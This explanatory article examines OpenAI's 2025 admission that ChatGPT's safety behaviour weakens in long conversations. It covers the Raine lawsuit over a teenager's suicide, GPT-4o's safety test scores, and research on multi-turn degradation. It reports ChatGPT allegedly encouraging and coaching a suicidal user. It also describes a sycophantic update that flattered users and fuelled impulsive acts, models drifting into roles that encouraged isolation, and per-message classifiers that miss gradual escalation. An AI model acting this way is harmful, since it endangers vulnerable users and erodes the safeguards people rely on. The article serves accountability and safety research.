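# OpenAI's 2025 admission that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations

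## What did OpenAI admit in August 2025?

On 26 August 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, acknowledged that ChatGPT's protections for people in crisis can weaken during a long conversation. In one paragraph of a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and can sometimes be less reliable in long ones. It said that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Safeguards here are any measures meant to keep ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, whether OpenAI trained them into the model or placed them around it. Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests and steer users towards help.

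In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later it might give the same user an answer that breaches its safeguards.

The post appeared on the day that Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, encouraged his self-destructive thoughts and coached him in planning his death (O'Brien and Ortutay, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, Associated Press, 2025). In November, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT was not to blame (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, Claims Journal, 2025).

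### The sequence of statements

Three weeks earlier, on 4 August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) conceded that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also announced pop-up reminders that suggest a break during long sessions, but it did not mention safeguards weakening as a conversation grows. A few days later, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model.

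The New York Times then published a long article on Adam Raine's death. According to *OpenAI will add parental controls for ChatGPT following teen’s death*, a report from the technology site The Verge, OpenAI first responded with a simple statement that opened with condolences, then followed up with the blog post after a backlash. OpenAI did not name Raine in the post, referring only to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT in acute crises. But in a message alerting employees to the post, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told them of Raine's death and wrote that some of ChatGPT's responses to him "highlight areas where our safeguards did not work as intended". Oman Observer's reprint of the Times article, *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, includes Simo's message.

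A spokesperson gave nearly the same admission to reporters who asked about the lawsuit. Fox LA's *California family sues OpenAI, blames ChatGPT for teen son's suicide* has the fullest version, which says the safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges" but "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", where parts of the safety training may degrade. OpenAI repeated these words the next day to the technology site Gizmodo, which published them in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The spokesperson left out the post's hotline example and promised continual improvement in general, whereas in the post OpenAI made a specific commitment about long conversations.

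The spokesperson's quoted words describe how ChatGPT can behave and contain no finding about Adam Raine's conversations. Duffy (2025), in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*, wrote more specifically for CNN that the company had acknowledged its protections might not have worked as intended if his chats went on for too long. The statement was easy to read as a comment on the case because it opened with condolences to the family.

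On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the next 120 days, to the end of the year. OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and would give parents controls over teenagers' accounts within a month. The post also restated "four focus areas" from the week before: help for more kinds of crisis, easier access to emergency services, links to trusted contacts, and protections for teenagers. Long conversations were not among the four. This does not show that OpenAI had dropped the work, because its August post had listed them separately, as a current shortcoming it was already fixing. But OpenAI now gave no public deadline or measure of success for fixing the one weakness that had made headlines.

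### The layers of protection

OpenAI describes ChatGPT's safeguards as layered, so that if one layer fails, another should catch the error. The admission concerns the first layer, the model's trained behaviour. OpenAI wrote in the August post that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive, empathic language.

Crisis referrals have their own heading in the post, but they also depend on the model's training. ChatGPT refers users who express suicidal intent to the 988 hotline in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain, and to an online directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI says this logic "is built into model behavior". The referral is therefore text that the model has learned to produce, and anything that weakens the effect of the training can weaken the referral too. A fixed banner that separate software inserted whenever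 certain words appeared would not have that problem.

A member of OpenAI's safety team told the Times, in an article that Oman Observer reprinted, that an earlier version of ChatGPT responded to language about suicide with a crisis hotline and did not engage further. Experts advised the company that continued dialogue might offer better support, and users found the abrupt cut-off jarring. OpenAI settled on what the employee called a middle ground, in which ChatGPT shares resources and keeps talking. As a result, a conversation about suicide can now run for hundreds of messages, and the trained behaviour has to hold in every one of them.

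The second layer consists of classifiers, which are separate programs that score messages or answers for harmful content and can trigger a block or a review. When OpenAI's classifiers identify an answer that goes against the safety training, the system blocks it automatically, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. The system also blocks images of self-harm for everyone. The classifiers assess content in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), so they can in principle stop an answer that the safety training failed to prevent.

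Break reminders are a much lighter measure. In the pop-up shown on 4 August, OpenAI asks whether this is a good time for a break, and one of the two buttons is labelled "Keep chatting". The reminder may shorten some conversations, but it doesn't change ChatGPT's answers if the conversation continues.

The last layer, human review, is for threats to other people. When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm others, it routes the conversation to a small team that can ban the account and, if the threat is imminent and serious, may refer the case to the police. The company wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy, and it described no equivalent review team for them. The Times asked when a human might view a conversation, and a spokesperson pointed to a help page that lists four circumstances: investigating abuse or a security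 incident, a user's request, legal reasons, and improving the model. The list does not include concern for the user's own safety. The only protections the post described for someone at risk of suicide were therefore the model's training and the classifiers behind it.

### Three weaknesses

Press coverage mostly reported a single admission, about long chats. OpenAI in fact conceded three weaknesses, and they call for different repairs.

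The best-known weakening happens within a single conversation. The model gives a worse answer later than it gave earlier, even though everything the user has said, including the first mention of suicide, is in principle still in the chat.

OpenAI conceded the next weakness less directly, in the same paragraph. It said it was "researching ways to ensure robust behavior across multiple conversations", so that ChatGPT would still react properly when a user who had disclosed suicidal thoughts in an earlier chat opened a new one. This implies that OpenAI could not yet ensure such behavior. In a new chat, the model may have no information about what the user disclosed the day before, so a question that should raise concern can look harmless. Even a model whose training held perfectly over a thousand messages would fail in this way. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a remedy called safety summaries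 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short, temporary notes on earlier signs of danger that the model receives in later conversations.

OpenAI also admitted that it had seen cases "where content that should have been blocked wasn’t", usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it’s seeing". A classifier triggers a block when its estimate of severity passes a threshold, so an estimate that is too low lets the content through. The company said it was tuning the thresholds. It did not connect this fault to conversation length, and a classifier can misjudge a message just as easily at the start of a chat as late in one.

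The faults can also combine. In OpenAI's hotline example, the unsafe answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier fails to block it. OpenAI attributed the first failure to the length of the conversation but left the second out of the example. It also did not say whether its classifiers do worse in long conversations. This matters because classifiers that stayed reliable would catch many of the unsafe answers the model gives as its own safeguards weaken.

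### What OpenAI left out

The paragraph on long conversations contains no numbers. It also cites neither of the documents where OpenAI regularly gives more exact information: the system card, which reports a model's safety tests at release, and the Model Spec, which publicly describes how OpenAI's models should behave.

OpenAI did not say which models it was describing. "The model" could mean GPT-4o, which Adam Raine used, GPT-5, which had just replaced it, or every model ChatGPT had ever run on. The distinction mattered that week because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after users complained about its removal. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. It did not give the starting rate or break the figure down by conversation length, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5's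 safeguards work any better late in a conversation.

OpenAI also did not say how long a conversation must be before the safeguards weaken. Its phrase, "after many messages over a long period of time", could describe an afternoon or half a year. Researchers usually measure length in turns, each made up of one user message and the model's answer. Suppose each turn has the same small chance *p* of an unsafe answer, independent of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in *n* turns is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is about 1% over ten turns and about 63% over a thousand. A user could therefore get a hotline number at the start and a dangerous answer months later even if the safeguards had not weakened, because there were so many chances for a mistake. Degradation, in the strict sense, means that *p* itself rises as the conversation gets longer. OpenAI says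 that degradation occurs, but its hotline example fits both explanations, and only test results broken down by turn could tell them apart.

It is also unclear how often the failure happens. "Sometimes" and "may" could mean one conversation in ten or one in a million, and at the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month, even a very rare failure would reach many people. OpenAI said the safeguards work "more reliably" in short exchanges but gave no measurements for short or long ones. An outside study published the same day gives some idea of how ChatGPT handles short exchanges. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT and two rival chatbots. All three regularly refused the six riskiest questions. But even in these short exchanges, ChatGPT consistently answered some slightly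 less direct questions that the lead author, Ryan McBain, thought it should have treated as red flags. The researchers listed the lack of multi-turn tests as a limitation, so their study could not check OpenAI's claim about long conversations.

Under a heading about why its systems fall short, OpenAI said only that "parts" of the model's safety training "may degrade". The phrase is misleading if taken literally, because training ends before a conversation begins and chatting with the model does not change what it learned. However, that training can have less influence on the next answer once the chat contains a lot of other text. OpenAI did not say what causes this change or which parts of the training are affected. Its only example was about suicide, so it was also unclear whether refusals on other dangerous subjects weaken in the same way.

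OpenAI wrote "We have learned over time", which places its discovery of the weakness before 26 August, but it gave no date. In a post on 4 August, the company said it had worked with more than 90 physicians on scoring guides for "complex, multi-turn conversations", so it was already concerned with how ChatGPT behaves beyond a single exchange. In the later post, OpenAI wrote that it "had planned to share more" about users in mental and emotional distress generally "after our next major update", but that the recent cases had persuaded it to speak sooner. It did not say whether the planned publication would have included the weakness in long conversations.

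## What had OpenAI's tests shown before the admission?

By 25 August 2025, OpenAI had published GPT-4o's scores on several safety tests, including a near-perfect score on the best-known one. OpenAI did not break these scores down by conversation length, so they could not show whether answers became more dangerous as a chat went on. The closest thing to such a measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, 19 days before the admission. It reports that GPT-4o did much worse on a set of multi-turn conversations than on an older set of tests.

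### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

OpenAI published the main account of GPT-4o's safety testing on 8 August, nearly three months after releasing the model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) deals mostly with the model's new voice features.

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers to red-team GPT-4o, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The subjects they covered included self-harm. Ten testers began with single-turn conversations (one prompt and one reply), and a group of 30 then tried both single-turn and multi-turn ones. The last two phases, with 65 testers each, used only multi-turn conversations, but OpenAI did not say how many turns these had. Red-teamers look for failures without measuring how common they are. OpenAI built several automated tests from what they found.

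Some of the multi-turn testing may also have come after the release in May, because the testers worked from early March to late June 2024 and OpenAI did not date the separate phases. In their updated lawsuit, the *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before a Google event. The dates in the system card do not settle that allegation.

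The card's main safety table gives GPT-4o a single score of 0.95 for text, meaning that 95% of its answers contained no disallowed content. The score is an average over many subjects, so GPT-4o could have done better or worse on self-harm.

OpenAI discussed prolonged use elsewhere in the August 2024 card, under societal impacts. Some early users had written to the model as though they had formed a bond with it. OpenAI considered these messages benign but wanted to investigate how such effects might develop "over longer periods of time". It also warned that a model that remembers details about its users could make them dependent on it. OpenAI was concerned here about users' attachment to the model and did not suggest that the model's refusals might weaken.

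OpenAI kept comparing newer models with GPT-4o when it released them. The system cards for o1, an early reasoning model (OpenAI, December 2024), and GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) contain more detailed results.

| Test | What it contains | GPT-4o, December 2024 | GPT-4o, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | Requests for disallowed content | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Challenging set | More difficult requests, written to measure further progress | 0.713 | 0.83 |
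| WildChat | Real ChatGPT conversations with harmful content | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Red-teaming set | Adversarial prompts on self-harm, extremism and other subjects | not reported | 0.50 |

The test closest to ordinary use drew on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each type of harm, OpenAI chose the 200 conversations in which its moderation classifier scored the user's last message highest. This method favours openly harmful requests and would tend to miss a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts an hour earlier but whose last message looks harmless, as in the hotline example OpenAI later gave.

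The public mostly saw the high scores. OpenAI also posted results on its Safety Evaluations Hub web page. eWeek reported that most of the models listed there scored close to 0.99 for declining harmful prompts, with two versions of GPT-4o slightly lower. Anyone who saw only the 0.99 figure could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT almost never gave a harmful answer.

### The two test sets in the GPT-5 card

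By the time it released GPT-5, OpenAI was calling the standard set "relatively saturated". Recent models all scored so close to the maximum that the results could no longer show whether a new model was safer than the last. OpenAI planned to stop publishing those results soon and to report a newer set, the Production Benchmarks, instead.

The Production Benchmarks had first appeared three weeks earlier, on 17 July, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). They are conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use, in several languages. OpenAI described them as "highly multiturn", unlike the standard set, meaning that each has multiple rounds of user input and model response. It did not say how many rounds were typical, so the conversations could be short or very long.

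OpenAI also did not explain whether the model being tested writes all the answers in a conversation or only continues an existing one. If the earlier answers are fixed, the test measures how the model responds to a given history, but not whether its own answers would have steered the conversation somewhere dangerous.

Both sets use the same score, not_unsafe. The model writes an answer, and a grader, which is itself a language model, checks that answer against OpenAI's policy for the subject. The score is the share of answers that pass:

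not_unsafe = answers without disallowed content ÷ all answers graded

A score of 0.95 means that five in every hundred answers broke the policy. The answers that passed were not necessarily good. A reply that overlooks obvious signs of despair and changes the subject can pass, as can one that expresses concern and gives a helpline number.

The score also treats minor and serious violations alike. GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on one category of sexual content, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and judged the violations to be minor.

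The grader can also make mistakes. OpenAI reported 75% agreement between human reviewers and a different grader, which looks for factual errors. Its description of the safety tests includes no such figure, so it is hard to know how meaningful a difference of a few points is.

### From 100% to 73.5%

The Raines' argument centres on a gap between GPT-4o's scores on two tests for "self-harm/instructions", the category covering whether the model gives instructions for self-harm. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, the GPT-5 card shows GPT-4o scoring 100% in the older standard set and 73.5% in the newer Production Benchmarks. On these figures, GPT-4o broke OpenAI's policy in none of its answers in the standard set and more than a quarter of those in the Production Benchmarks.

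The complaint inaccurately describes both figures as success rates for "identifying" such content. The not_unsafe metric measures what the model writes, not whether it has recognised a user in danger.

The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts" and had thereby concealed the danger of long conversations. The claim about one-off prompts plausibly describes the standard set, since OpenAI contrasts that set with the multi-turn one, although OpenAI does not say that every test in the standard set is a single prompt. The claim is too strong as a description of all OpenAI's testing, because three of the four red-teaming phases for GPT-4o included multi-turn conversations.

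The Raines took both figures from OpenAI's own publication, which also weakens the allegation of concealment. But OpenAI did little to draw attention to them. The two scores are in separate tables, and OpenAI's comments on the Production Benchmarks cover hate, harassment, sexual content and illicit advice but not self-harm.

The bigger problem is that the gap doesn't isolate the effect of length. OpenAI designed the Production Benchmarks "specifically to be more challenging" and told readers to expect lower scores. The newer conversations therefore differ from the older tests in at least two ways: they have more turns, and OpenAI chose them to be hard. Separating the two effects would require giving GPT-4o the same hard requests both at the start of a chat and after many turns, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

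Difficulty alone might produce a gap this large. GPT-4o scored 71.3% on the challenging set in December 2024, slightly below the 73.5% it scored later. The comparison is only suggestive, because the challenging set covers many subjects and OpenAI did not say how long its conversations are.

A model's score also depends on how the company collected its hard examples. OpenAI created the red-teaming set in the GPT-4.5 card by attacking o3-mini, which then scored 0.26 on it, while GPT-4o scored 0.50 and o1 scored 0.63. o3-mini scored low largely because the testers had kept the prompts that worked against it.

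GPT-4o's score may have been affected in a similar way. OpenAI explained in October 2025 that it had built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". In the system card for GPT-5.1, a later model, OpenAI described the set as representing "challenging examples" from real use. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so many of the cases may have been its own failures. Its score of 73.5% therefore does not mean that a quarter of its real answers on this subject were unsafe.

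Other models' scores fell far less on the newer set. In July, ChatGPT agent, a reasoning model that can also carry out tasks on the web, scored 1.000 on self-harm in the standard set and 0.947 on self-harm instructions in the Production Benchmarks. The reasoning model o3 scored 0.894 on the same Production Benchmarks category. GPT-4o was thus unusually weak on these conversations, but this could have been because they were long, because they were difficult, or because OpenAI had selected them partly from the model's mistakes.

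The 73.5% score may not describe the exact version of GPT-4o that Adam Raine used. For models still in use, OpenAI took its comparison scores from the latest versions, and it had updated GPT-4o since his death in April.

The gap is therefore consistent with degradation, in the strict sense of a rising risk per turn, but is not specific evidence of it. It does support the simpler criticism that a perfect score on the standard set gave very little indication of how GPT-4o would answer in difficult conversations. This criticism would hold even if length had no effect.

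### The withdrawn update of April 2025

Three months before publishing the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI learned that its tests could miss a serious problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of truth or safety. OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

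The first public explanation was OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to the following evening. OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and had not fully considered how their "interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

This concerns a different problem from the August admission, though the two sound similar. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account from 2 May, explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. So it had overlooked the difference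 between what pleases a user immediately and what serves them over time. It did not say that the model's safeguards weakened within a conversation.

The Raines quote the remark in their complaint as an admission about GPT-4o in general, but OpenAI was talking about an update released two weeks after Adam Raine's death. That version cannot have played a part in his case. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that it had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

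The May post gives more detail about how OpenAI tested its models. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by "a malicious user". OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy or its research on emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for a harmful attachment to ChatGPT. Some expert testers had felt that the updated model was slightly off, but the automated tests and a small trial with users looked good, and OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called wrong.

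Tests built around malicious users check whether a determined person can force the model to produce something harmful, which makes them a poor fit for someone in crisis. A person in despair may not be trying to get around any safeguards, and a model that agrees too readily with whatever they write can still be dangerous. OpenAI conceded that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. By 2 May 2025, it knew that its launch tests did not cover some of the behaviour that matters most to vulnerable users. It promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

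OpenAI did later test for sycophancy. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scores 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast model scores 0.052, where lower is better. In an early trial with real users, the share of answers that were sycophantic fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. But the first test used a fixed set of messages and the second a random sample of answers, so neither measured whether the model becomes more agreeable as a conversation continues.

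### Early August 2025

In its post of 4 August, OpenAI brought conversation length into its public statements on well-being, presenting new break reminders as a way of "keeping you in control of your time". It evidently thought that very long sessions could be bad for users, but the reason it gave was the time they spent, not the safety of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI worked with psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners from more than 30 countries to write scoring guides for multi-turn conversations. These guides are the closest the post comes to a test of longer chats. OpenAI was still developing its tools for detecting distress.

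Three days later, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described emotional dependency and distress as "particularly challenging to measure", partly because such conversations seemed rare. It was still working on benchmarks reliable enough to publish, so GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model before OpenAI had released any test results for these problems. The results it released in October showed that the August version of GPT-5 had scored poorly.

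The Raines allege that OpenAI discovered the weakening of its safeguards well before admitting it, either during rushed testing before GPT-4o's release or in the months afterwards, and hid it from customers, the public and regulators. None of OpenAI's earlier publications shows when it found out. The Production Benchmarks show that OpenAI had a large set of graded multi-turn conversations by 17 July 2025, so it could probably have checked whether failures became more frequent in later turns. Establishing whether and when anyone at the company did so would require its internal records.

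## Why would safeguards weaken as a conversation grows?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a mechanism, and its August 2025 post gave none. It came slightly closer in May 2026, when it explained that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. That explains how a model can miss a danger, but not why a model that has already pointed someone to a hotline would later stop doing so.

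Outside researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true. For each answer, a chatbot's software feeds the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, back into the model, which predicts how the text continues. Most of the explanations concern how the growing text affects those predictions. Few of the experiments used GPT-4o, and several tested arithmetic or coding instead of conversations about suicide, so they show what can happen in a language model but don't establish what happened in ChatGPT.

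### Safety training on short exchanges

A model's training is most reliable in situations that resemble the training examples. If most safety examples consist of one dangerous request and one good refusal, the model has had little training on situations like the two-hundredth message of an intimate conversation. OpenAI did not give the length of its training conversations in either post. Ordinary use offers few long examples. Jain, Park and colleagues note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) that WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, averages only 2.5 turns per user.

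*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment comparing how models perform over one turn and over several. Models received the instructions for tasks such as coding and maths problems either all at once or in pieces, with a simulated user giving at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction to 65% with the pieces. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse with the pieces, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task was much wider.

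This fits the idea that models learn mainly from complete, single requests, although Laban and colleagues did not test that idea by varying the training. The drop also appeared in conversations of just two turns. This suggests that it happens when a conversation goes from one turn to several, whereas OpenAI described safeguards that weaken as the exchange goes on.

In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), researchers safety-trained small text-and-image models on multi-turn conversations, then tracked the share of test conversations that stayed safe over ten turns. With the original models, the share fell quickly, often to below half, while the retrained models stayed safe for longer. Multi-turn training evidently helps, but it could do so by making every turn safer, including the first.

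### Earlier answers as examples

Language models tend to continue patterns. If a conversation contains several answers in rhyme, the next answer will probably rhyme too. In a long chat, the model's own earlier answers form such a pattern, which may outweigh what the model learned in training.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as one new word arrived per turn. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best in that test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the history at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse when the history contained more errors, and length could not explain the difference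 because the history was equally long each time.

Even models with more than 200 billion parameters deteriorated when the history contained errors, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when it was correct. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) extends the finding to commercial models. In a spatial reasoning test, it compared each model's accuracy on a problem with and without two earlier mistakes in the chat. For GPT-4.1 the correlation was only 0.13, so its accuracy on a problem without the mistakes was a poor predictor of its accuracy with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73.

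The closest evidence on unsafe answers to people in despair comes from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine chatbots in conversations with simulated psychiatric patients. A separate model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). From the first reply that scored 7 or more, the researchers continued the conversation twice, once with the bad reply left in and once with it replaced by a calmer one. Over the next five turns, replies in the calmer version scored about 0.4 points lower, with no clear sign of the benefit fading. One bad answer therefore does seem to make the following ones worse, though only modestly.

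Imitation better explains why failures persist than why they begin. In OpenAI's example, the chatbot starts by referring the user to a hotline, so imitation alone should lead to more referrals. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated conversation like this, in which a chatbot that had offered help kept offering it and became more urgent by turn 12. For replies to become unsafe after a good start, something else has to cause the first failure, or small concessions have to add up.

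### Drift from the assistant character

A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of speaker by training on large amounts of text. Later training makes one of them, a helpful and careful assistant, the default. If the safeguards are part of that character, they could weaken when a conversation draws the model into another role, such as a devoted companion.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played up to 275 roles and while it answered as its default character. They used the average difference between the two, a direction they called the "Assistant Axis", to measure how close any answer was to the default character.

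They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the users. In coding and writing conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant character. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, all three drifted well away from it. The researchers also replayed two conversations with simulated users in severe distress. The original replies encouraged isolation and missed signs of danger. When the researchers kept the internal activity within its normal range, the models encouraged contact with other people instead. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the drift helped to cause the bad replies.

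The length of a conversation may matter less than what the user says in it. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from one answer to the next. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position. On that reading, a conversation weakens the assistant character when it becomes emotional, and long conversations are risky largely because there is more time for that to happen. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none used reasoning.

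### Sycophancy and memory

A model has to disagree with the user to decline a request or challenge a hopeless belief. As the chat grows, the model has more of the user's views to agree with, and a tendency to flatter could gradually override the safety training.

Jain and colleagues tested how real conversations affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students each used GPT-4.1 Mini in one continuous chat, sending an average of 90 queries. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which online forum readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that this person was at fault. Each model answered with no background, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile drawn from that history.

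| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Estimated change with chat history | Estimated change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

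For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full history. This matters for ChatGPT because its memory feature can carry information about a user into a new chat. If that information includes the user's attitudes, ChatGPT could be agreeable from the start, and its safeguards might then be weaker from the first message. The length of the current conversation would be a poor guide to the risk. However, when the researchers supplied the profile, they also told the models to personalise their answers, and they suspect that this instruction had more influence than the information itself.

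The experiment compares answers with and without background, so it does not show sycophancy building up from turn to turn. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) does not show this either. It examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and behaviour that common can do harm without increasing. Conversations tended to run more than twice as long after either side declared romantic interest, but the researchers could not tell whether such declarations prolong conversations or result from heavy use.

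### Early warning signs in a long text

Suppose someone mentions suicidal thoughts at the start of a chat and asks an ambiguous question hours later. The model has to connect the two through attention, a calculation that weights parts of the text by their relevance to the next word. As the chat grows, the early sentence is weighed against more text.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Li and colleagues, who found that models strayed significantly from their opening instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The researchers suggested fading attention as a cause but did not establish it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites research in which length alone hurt performance, even when the added text was blank space. In that paper's own experiments, a counter stayed accurate when the model wrote it out at every turn, but in another team's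 tests, a count went wrong when the model had to keep it implicitly. By analogy, a model may be most likely to lose track of a disclosure that nobody mentions again.

A model can detect a warning sign and still respond badly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which a simulated user's distress increased, with and without a delusional story around it. The models detected the distress about equally well in both, but two smaller open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, intervened far less often when the story was present. Across all the models, the story raised the odds of an intervention by 62% while distress was mild and suppressed intervention only in the critical phase. A reminder of what the user said earlier would help a model that had lost track of it, but might do little for one that had detected the danger and gone along with the story anyway.

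### Classifiers that judge messages singly

The safeguards around the model can fail over a long conversation even if the model's behaviour is stable. A classifier that reads one message at a time will pass a sequence in which no single message is alarming. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) makes this point about psychosis, where each reply may look harmless even though the whole conversation points to a breakdown. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites work on gradual escalation that keyword filters and checks on single responses miss.

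Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that such harm is "largely invisible" to filters of this type. But in their 810 conversations, the average score for individual turns correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, so a capable judge with clinical criteria can detect much of the problem turn by turn. An ordinary filter that looks only for disallowed content may still miss it, but the study did not test such a filter.

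OpenAI's August post doesn't specify how much of a conversation its classifiers analyze. Indirect language may be a bigger obstacle than length. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that, in simulated crises based on real cases, 54.8% of harmful responses occurred in the first two stages, when users expressed their distress only indirectly.

### Exposure or degradation?

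An unsafe answer can appear late in a conversation without any of these mechanisms, because risk adds up over many turns even if the risk per turn stays constant. If that risk is 0.5%, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 4.9% over 10 turns and 63% over 200.

Now suppose that the chance rises evenly from 0.5% at the first turn to 2% at the two-hundredth.

| | At least one unsafe answer in turns 1–10 | In turns 191–200 | In all 200 turns | Expected number of unsafe answers |
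|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 63% | 1 |
| Rising from 0.5% to 2% | 5.2% | 18% | 92% | 2.5 |

A ten-turn test would barely show whether the safeguards degrade, but in the last ten turns the risk is almost four times as high if they do.

Both rows assume that an unsafe answer at one turn does not change the chance of another. Sinha and colleagues start with the same assumption, then show that their models violate it. If one unsafe answer makes another more likely, failures will cluster in fewer conversations. At the same average rate per turn, fewer than 63% of 200-turn conversations would then contain an unsafe answer.

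To tell exposure from degradation, researchers need to know the turn at which each conversation first fails. They can then calculate the hazard, the risk among conversations that have been safe so far:

h(t) = conversations with their first unsafe answer at turn t ÷ conversations with no unsafe answer before turn t

A rising hazard (the chance of a first safeguard failure at each turn, given none before it) suggests that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, while a flat one suggests that longer conversations only give them more chances to fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a hazard model to study when AI agents break off a task, and estimates a separate baseline risk for each of 20 steps. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) is more relevant here because it records the turn at which the first breach occurs in simulated mental health conversations.

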